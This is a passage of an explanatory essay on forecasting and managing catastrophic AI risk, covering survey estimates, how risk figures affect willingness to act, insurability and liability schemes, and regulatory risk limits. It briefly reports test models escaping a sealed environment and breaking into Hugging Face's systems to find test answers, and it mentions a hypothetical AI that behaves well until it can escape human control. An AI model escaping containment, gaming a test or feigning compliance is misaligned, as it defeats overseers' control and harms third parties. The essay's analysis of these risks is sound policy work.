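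Other habits make estimates too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump had to get past six obstacles and Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each. Trump won, probably because a candidate who got past one obstacle was likely to get past the others. A forecaster who divides an AI catastrophe into many steps can make the same error. People also tend to expect the future to resemble the present. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons to think so less persuasive and set them aside, since the people asking for restrictions rely on high estimates.

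### Replies to the case against numbers

One reply is the same objection made to Knight, that every decision implies some odds. A government that turns down a $1 billion safeguard against a $1 trillion loss is acting as if the safeguard would lower the chance of that loss by less than 1 in 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor also hint at numbers themselves. When an American official described a 15 percent chance of doom as optimistic, they answered that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which suggests a figure near 0.015 percent. They also make a forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

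This reply shows that people who refuse to give numbers still have beliefs about likelihood, and that stating those beliefs would let others check whether they are consistent. It does not show that anyone's number is accurate. The government in the example also only needs to decide whether the chance is above or below 1 in 1,000, which is easier than estimating the chance itself.

A reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restrictions would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that whoever wants to restrict freedom must prove the danger. This is a reasonable principle about the burden of proof, but it provides no evidence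 about the size of the risk, and someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else could just as reasonably put the burden on the companies.

People can check forecasts of smaller harms before any catastrophe occurs. Harford likes AIRO partly for this reason, because its models also predict lesser disasters. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031, so some evidence about who is right should arrive within a few years.

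Going from 50 deaths to 8 billion would still require a lot of extrapolation. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the chance of a given death toll fell regularly as the toll rose. Extending that trend to the whole of humanity gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more, so a slight bend in the trend could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and those deaths came from weaker systems than the ones people fear.

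The tournament has also provided a first test of whether accuracy on short-range questions is related to estimates of extinction risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results do not favor either high or low estimates.

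### Forecasters underestimated AI progress

Those 38 questions did reveal one consistent error. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had on average given 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that anyone who used these forecasts at all should prefer the superforecasters', but on AI progress the experts did better. (Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so forecasters don't underestimate every technology.)

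Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94 percent.

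These errors weaken the claim that the estimates of catastrophe are too high, but less than they may seem to. A forecaster has to judge both how soon very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to kill people once it does. Forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it has, but that record provides no evidence about how dangerous it will be, because someone could have predicted every benchmark correctly and still be badly wrong about whether humans will keep control.

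### Can AI forecasters do better?

AI models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases that claim on the institute's own benchmark of questions about politics, finance and other subjects. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares each new model with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. In a live contest, which avoids that problem, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

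It is unclear whether that skill carries over to forecasting catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as an open question even for forecasts of when AI will match humans, where the main difficulty is that people disagree about what would count. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes two further obstacles. First, the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI models did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. How a policy would change the risk of catastrophe is also a conditional question. Second, AI forecasters, like humans, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

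Even if the models matched superforecasters, that would not help much, because nobody knows how good superforecasters are at this question. The models may also be repeating what humans have already written. In Kauk's survey, the middle 90 percent of the models' answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the human researchers' 0 to 70 percent. Of the models' explanations, 18 percent referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may suggest a consensus that humans do not have. AIRO's models do their own research, but they can find the LEAP results on the web, so their agreement with the experts about 2030 is weak confirmation.

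### What the numbers are good for

The charge of false precision is right about any single figure, since Hubinger's 10 percent and a superforecaster's 0.38 percent sound like measurements but are not. Giving a range partly solves this. Median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 run from 1 percent, among experts who assume slow progress, to 6 percent for AIRO, and individual estimates spread much further. A range like that helps a government that would otherwise have assumed the risk was either zero or overwhelming, but it describes what informed people believe, and the truth could lie outside it.

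Comparisons between scenarios are more reliable because, as with the reactor engineers' rankings, an error that affects both sides equally cancels out. The median LEAP expert considered a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. People can also observe how fast AI is improving and revise their estimates accordingly. Someone who accepts both LEAP figures for 2050 and considers slow and rapid progress equally likely should put the risk at 3 percent. If that person concludes from the results in mathematics that rapid progress is 80 percent likely, the figure rises to 4.2 percent. However, a mistake that all the experts share about why faster progress is dangerous would not cancel out.

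These estimates are too rough to show whether the risk is just above or just below a limit. Suppose a government decided to tolerate a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Experts who assume slow progress would put the risk right at the limit, Opus 5 would put it slightly over, and a small change in the question's wording could reverse either answer. A much stricter limit would be easier to apply. The LEAP experts' 2 percent by 2050 amounts to about 1 in 1,200 per year, so if the limit were one in a million per year, the experts would have to be overestimating the risk about 800 times for AI to meet it. Errors that large are possible, as the survey of college graduates showed, but anyone who assumes the experts made one should have to explain where they went wrong.

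## Do numbers make people more or less willing to act?

A government could have a sound estimate of the risk from AI and still do nothing about it. Critics of risk management say that numbers make this more likely. They argue that people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows, that people ignore or exaggerate small probabilities, and that once an expert puts a number on a danger, everyone else treats it as a technical matter and leaves it to the experts. Psychologists have tested the first two claims many times. The best evidence on the third comes from experiments with military officers.

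### Large numbers of victims

In *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, the psychologist Slovic (2006) asks why people who would make great efforts to rescue one person in need become indifferent when that person is one of many. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) had earlier tested a version of this in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. They told 162 students about a water-purification plane that could keep some 1,500 sick Rwandan refugees alive each day, in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.5 for small camps and 4.5 for large ones. They chose to send the plane to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large camps 59 percent of the time. These figures exclude students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

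In another experiment, 165 students imagined running a charity and said how many lives a medical treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds wanted the treatment to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Among them, the median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students saw three treatments side by side, most preferred the one that saved the most lives. Numbing therefore comes partly from judging each case alone.

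The students seem to have responded to the share of victims saved. The result is therefore hard to apply to preventing extinction, which would save everyone. The numbing is more likely to affect small reductions in the risk. Lowering the chance of extinction from 5 to 4.9 percent sounds trivial, but with 8 billion people alive it would save an expected 8 million lives.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also cite a study of how people perceive the death tolls of wars, which found roughly this relationship:

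perceived size = k × deaths^0.32

On that curve, ten times as many deaths seem about twice as bad. If the curve continued that far, extinction would seem only about twice as bad as a catastrophe that killed 10 percent of humanity. But when people saw the same totals expressed as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99 and the numbing almost disappeared.

In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst, but only about a quarter of a British control group thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was worse than the step from 0 to 80. The share rose to about half when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they added that humanity, if it survived, would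 have a very long and very good future. The death tolls were the same each time, so people's answers changed because of how the researchers described what extinction would prevent.

### Small probabilities

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) collects evidence that people tend to sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe" instead of weighing how likely they are. In insurance experiments, people pay little or nothing to cover risks below some probability threshold, and far more than the expected loss to cover risks above it. One study found that people would pay about the same premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. In another, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 1 in 4 million per trip, and 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1 percent.

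The choice of time period could matter in the same way for AI. The LEAP experts' 2 percent by 2050 is probably easier to dismiss when someone restates it as 1 in 1,200 per year.

People make the opposite error when they dread the outcome. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid an experiment that might end in a $20 penalty, or in a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Some read that the chance was 1 percent, others that it was 99 percent. In a similar test, Sunstein later asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half of them read a gruesome description of the cancer.

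| Harm | Probabilities compared | Payment at the lower one | Payment at the higher one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 penalty | 1% and 99% | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | 1% and 99% | $7 | $10 |
| Cancer, plain description | 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | $71 | $194 |
| Cancer, gruesome description | 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | $133 | $241 |

The payments for the penalty and the shock are medians, and those for cancer are means. All of them are hypothetical.

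The probability mattered a great deal for the money and hardly at all for the shock. Sunstein calls this probability neglect, but his own test supports it only weakly. A tenfold increase in risk multiplied the payment by 2.7 when the risk was described plainly and by 1.8 when it was described gruesomely. With so few students, that difference could easily be chance. It is clearer that neither group came close to paying ten times as much.

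If these results carry over to AI, the effect of a number depends on what its readers already feel. Someone who vividly imagines extinction would react to a 1 percent chance much as they would to 10 percent, so the figure would neither calm nor alarm them. Someone who feels nothing might dismiss LEAP's 0.3 percent by 2030 as zero. If a government wants people to take a danger seriously, Sunstein advises it to describe the worst case and leave out the statistics.

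He also cites studies in which people became more worried after discussing a small risk, even though most of what they heard was trustworthy reassurance that it was tiny. In another study, people felt far more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was identical. This gap in perceived threat was nearly as large as the one produced by a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Critics who expect expert figures to reduce alarm about a dreaded danger have to explain why reassuring figures have so often failed to do so.

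### What officials do with a percentage

Intelligence agencies have often avoided percentages for the opposite reason. They worry that a number will make a guess look like solid knowledge and so make leaders too ready to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel, and about 3,000 members of the public recruited online.

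In one experiment, participants read proposals such as a mission to rescue three hostages in Syria. Half read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and the rest read that there was a 65 percent chance they were there. All the other probabilities also appeared as words for the first group and as matching percentages for the second. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported the mission and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

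Percentages made people more cautious, but among officials the effect depended heavily on one scenario. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage proposal, average support for the mission fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. Support also fell among the public. Another 208 officials judged a wider set of proposals, including a drone strike and aid to local forces, and their support fell by 0.1 overall, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

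Some of the caution in that scenario may come from how the researchers converted words into percentages. They turned an "unlikely" chance of hurting civilians into 35 percent, but according to an older survey that they use elsewhere in the paper, people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent. So officials who read the percentages may have been judging a mission about twice as dangerous to civilians as the one described in words. The researchers did show everyone where each word stood on a seven-step scale, which should have reduced the misunderstanding. The percentages also made it easier to see that the plan had little more than an even chance of rescuing the hostages alive. A 65 percent chance that they are there, times an 80 percent chance of getting them out alive if they are, is only 52 percent, which is lower than "likely" and "very likely" suggest.

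This is the closest thing to a test of whether figures make people treat an alarm as a technical matter. It partly supports the critics, because officials who saw percentages wanted more information before acting. The implications for AI depend on the action being considered. More caution would delay a company's release of a powerful model, but it could also delay a government's halt to AI development, which is what the critics fear.

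Numbers caused a different problem when participants had to supply them. In a second experiment, officials and members of the public estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true or would come true, using either percentages or seven set phrases. Officials who used percentages were 14 percent less accurate than those who used phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Among the better-performing half of participants, the difference was not significant. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty.

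Using words instead of numbers does not avoid these difficulties. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that readers often misunderstand the official vocabularies for uncertainty used by the UN's climate panel and by American and British intelligence. Readers did better with vocabularies that the researchers based on how people use the words.

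Officials might also fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which people read facts such as the unemployment rate with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a range for AI risk, but the ranges in the experiments were narrow and came from statistical agencies. The public might not react as calmly to a range as wide as the AI experts' in the 2022 tournament.

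### Surveys and message tests on AI

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, such as by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups.

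A test of this kind ranks messages against one another, so the extinction messages might still have moved some people. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and one odd message about an AI therapist was enough to lower the whole mental health theme's result. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate extinction to their own lives, but they concede they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Fear of mass death cannot be the whole explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction.

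Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely and did not name AI, only about 2 percent did both. This means that about 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else, a difference that rounding could explain.

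Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on what people wanted politicians to deal with first. Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see it affect their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. Saying that these people "don't care" is too strong, though, because that would include a voter who ranked AI third.

Public awareness of the risk, at least, is growing. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) describes surveys in which Americans named the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the latest survey. Each survey had about 300 participants, so any one figure could be off by about five points,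 but the rise is too large to be due to chance.

Direct argument can also change minds, at least among people who come to listen. Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who had co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten people who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

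The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree. The survey also measured only opinions and did not record whether anyone acted on them.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, as some critics worry. They had 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more.

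None of these AI studies isolates the effect of giving people a number. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme and style of persuasion, Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, and the pollsters varied nothing. Everyone at the Harvard talk had to state a probability, so we can't tell whether doing so made them more or less concerned. Researchers could test the effect directly by telling one group that AI could cause human extinction, a second that a leading researcher puts the chance at 1 percent, and a third that a leading researcher puts it at more than 10 percent, as Hubinger did. They would then count how many people in each group wrote to a legislator or gave money.

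Without such a test, the claim that numbers reduce urgency is plausible but unproven. The poll is some evidence against it. The voters who expected AI to cause extinction ranked other issues higher even though no one had given them a probability, so public indifference can evidently arise without risk managers.

### When urgency does harm

The charge also assumes that more urgency would produce better policy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, frightened Americans bought gas masks and antibiotics, and many stopped flying. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people who drive instead of flying increase their risk. Governments are also affected, and Sunstein (2003) argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that the legal system often responds to the public's neglect of probability.

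The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a case with much worse consequences. Friedman and colleagues recount that American officials gave the impression of having reliable intelligence that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction, when they had circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. If they had made clear how speculative the claim was, they might have found the war harder to justify.

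An alarmed government could make similar mistakes with AI, for example by racing to build a dangerous system before a rival does. It could also settle for quick, visible measures. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with concerns about jobs and children, but they admit that this might produce only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

Delay can be worse than haste, and Friedman and colleagues note that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right. American law offers one way to act quickly but with some discipline. In a 1980 case about workplace chemicals, the Supreme Court required the safety regulator to show a "significant" risk before imposing a limit. Under a rule like that, the regulator cannot act without an estimate of the risk.

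Alarm also fades. Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then declines steadily as memories weaken. In *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2013) say that the numbers of dead in Darfur failed to move people. They recommend making genocide feel real, but conclude that feelings are not enough and that countries also need laws and institutions that commit them to respond. Alarm about AI would accomplish most if it led a government to set up a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous system, because the regulator would remain after the public lost interest.

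## Can catastrophic AI risk be insured?

Insurance, like regulation, continues after public alarm fades, because insurers charge for a danger every year. If insurers could price the risk of an AI catastrophe, developers would pay for that risk in advance and could lower their premiums by taking more care. But insurers cover only risks with certain features, and an AI catastrophe has few of them.

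### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers often judge a new risk by criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense them to six, which car crashes largely meet:

| Condition | Car crashes | AI catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses are accidental | mostly | usually, from the developer's side |
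| Insurers can estimate their frequency and size | yes, from past claims | no past cases, and experts disagree widely |
| Losses are independent | roughly | no, one event harms everyone |
| The insurer can pay the largest loss | yes | no |
| Both sides can accept the premium | yes | only with a low limit on the payout |
| Customers still take care once insured | mostly, since they pay part of each loss | uncertain, since a developer can't lose more than it owns |

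Insurance fails most clearly for the largest losses. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. That would come to $1,375 per death if a catastrophe killed 10 percent of humanity. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, also estimates that no single firm can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and calls existential risks commercially uninsurable.

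Smaller AI losses can be insured. Leung and colleagues judge that hallucination, in which an AI system states something false as fact, meets all six conditions, because each mistake usually harms one customer and a contract can limit the payout.

### Why shared losses defeat pooling

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies a policy that pays $1 million, and each company has a 1 in 100 chance of claiming in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 a year, and in roughly 19 years out of 20 the number will be between 4 and 16. If it charges $12,000 per policy and keeps $10 million in reserve, it can pay 22 claims in a year. A year with more than 22 claims would occur less than once in 3,000 years.

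Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and that claims arise only from a defect that has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in that model each year. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. Ignoring interest, it would have to save every premium for 83 years to cover that bill, and there is a 56 percent chance that the defect would appear before then. Finding more customers would not help, because doubling the number of linked policies would also double the bill.

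The insurer could instead raise the $1 billion from investors beforehand. If they wanted 8 percent a year for risking their money, that would cost $80 million a year on top of the expected claims. Each policy would then cost at least $90,000, or 9 percent of the cover. Trout reports a similar figure from conversations with insurers, who might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes for 6 to 10 percent of that amount. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.5 percent or less. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

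### Exclusions and new cover

*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' business policies still didn't mention AI. These policies may therefore cover AI losses that the insurers never priced.

Many insurers are preparing to remove this cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation could be enough to cancel the cover. A standard exclusion for generative AI, which any American insurer can adopt, took effect on January 1, 2026. In July, its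 publisher confirmed that it was drafting another for AI agents.

An insurer that files an exclusion may never use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are instead writing explicit AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

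There is also a small market in policies made for AI. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold cover that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla insures customers against AI errors for up to $25 million each. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, insures them for up to $50 million. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a public position on a threat, they claimed to cover it 53 percent of the time and excluded it 20 percent. The researchers relied partly on marketing material and expect the contracts themselves to show less cover. They found no product that covers a widely used model failing at many insured companies at once.

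The companies that build these models can't buy enough insurance even for ordinary lawsuits. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times as much, from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Existing policies cover catastrophes even less, because they almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

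### The nuclear arrangement

Private insurers would not cover commercial reactors on terms that utilities could afford, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, the law for which Brookhaven's scientists had prepared WASH-740. Reactor owners now have to accept responsibility for almost any harm to the public from a severe accident, whoever was at fault, but only up to a limit. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts available for each accident:

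| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Industry pool | owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | the same owners, up to 5 percent more | about $0.8 billion |
| Damage above about $16.3 billion | whoever Congress decides | no set amount |

Only the private layer has a price set in advance. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor as about $1.1 million. Ignoring costs and smaller claims, insurers would break even at that price if they paid the full $500 million about once every 450 years per site.

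Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, 50 times the rate in WASH-1400. Trout says experience has shown the insurers to be more accurate, but the meltdown record doesn't clearly support that. Worldwide counts put the rate between 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 4,800 reactor-years. The insurers' estimate was therefore about as far off as the one in WASH-1400, but it was too high rather than too low, which is the safer error for an insurer.

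Nobody has to estimate the probability of losses above $500 million, because reactor owners pay into the industry pool only after an accident and the cap removes liability for whatever the pool can't cover. Trout notes that, after inflation, the private insurance layer is not much larger than it was in 1957. Insurers have had almost seventy years to study reactors, they inspect them regularly, and they have made money on them, yet they still cover only about 3 percent of the capped liability.

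The Fukushima accident did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the shortfall a subsidy to the nuclear industry. Supporters reply that the system pays victims quickly, as it did after Three Mile Island, when insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

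CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar federal backstop for AI losses that hit many companies at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favors one and suggests that the government could require security measures from developers in return. But CSIS points out that reactors are in known places and have one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses throughout the economy. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. If five of them had to raise $15 billion after an accident, each would owe $3 billion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects more generally that state support may let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses.

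### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Ordinary damages therefore give developers too little reason to be careful. Weil would hold developers liable even without proof of negligence and require them to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. He would also have courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one.

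The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is the sort of accident Weil has in mind. CSIS recounts that OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in a sealed environment when the models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The models did not touch customer data, so ordinary damages might be small compared with what a more dangerous escape could cost.

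Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss. If a court awards $1 billion in punitive damages whenever a near miss happens, the developer's expected penalty is $100 million, equal to the expected harm it would otherwise ignore. But if the chance of a near miss is only 1 in 1,000, the award has to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil concedes, in a post for LawAI, that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks when warning shots are unlikely.

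Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that punitive damages of this kind might be unconstitutional, and that companies might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their systems safer. Trout adds that courts would have to estimate how closely a small accident is related to a catastrophe. In the example, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would award $10 billion for the same near miss.

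### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the government directly charge developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The fee would be based on the estimated risk of disaster, and in return the government would take on the developer's liability. Part of the money would fund safety research.

Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, the government would pay more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents expect 15 percent of the group to put a risk above 1 percent, and 30 percent do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests leaving out a company's own estimate when setting its fee.

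This method might reveal what experts believe, but those beliefs may still be wrong. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, so a fee proportional to the risk could vary by a factor of 48 within that range. The fee could still discourage the most dangerous training, but its size would depend heavily on which experts the government asked and how it combined their answers.

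Human extinction would leave nobody to make or pay a claim. Trout acknowledges that this applies to governments as much as to companies, and says that for existential risks the fee is effectively a tax on danger. That answers the objection, since developers would pay the tax before any extinction. But the scheme would no longer be insurance, because it would not compensate anyone for extinction.

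### Which AI losses insurance can discipline

Insurance can help reduce ordinary AI losses, such as those from false statements and faulty products, which happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. But insurers would have to inspect their customers better than cyber insurers have. CSIS cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price, enforced security requirements inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransom payments.

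Larger accidents that society could survive are harder to insure. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes liability on the nuclear model, with compulsory insurance and a cap, and suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. Trout's 2025 article proposes requiring the leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover each. At a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, that minimum would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout hopes this would push them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could employ their engineers and pay for safety research that would benefit them all. The proposal is plausible for a handful of rich companies, but it needs a law, because insurers won't offer that much cover on their own.

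Insurance can reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, if the precautions that prevent insured accidents also prevent the largest ones. Limits on what an AI agent can access might prevent both. But Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system would produce no claims for an insurer to learn from. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning shots while doing little about the catastrophic risk. An insurer would then see fewer claims and might lower the premium, even though the danger of extinction had not changed.

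## How much risk should be tolerated, and who has set a limit for AI?

To forbid activities that are too dangerous, a regulator has to decide how much risk to tolerate. Regulators of factories, reactors and aircraft have stated their limits as probabilities. These figures measure different things, though people often quote them side by side as if they were equivalent. Some limit the risk to one person, others limit the chance of an accident that kills many people, and the best-known aviation figure applies to a single kind of failure in one aircraft. Since 2024, AI companies and governments have promised to set limits too, but the policies and laws they have produced do not state an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

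### Britain's three bands

In the 1980s Sir Frank Layfield led a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station at Sizewell, on the English coast. Following a recommendation in his report, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, published a comparison of nuclear and other risks in 1988. HSE argued that the public should have an accurate account of industrial risks and how industry controls them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set out the same approach for hazards in general.

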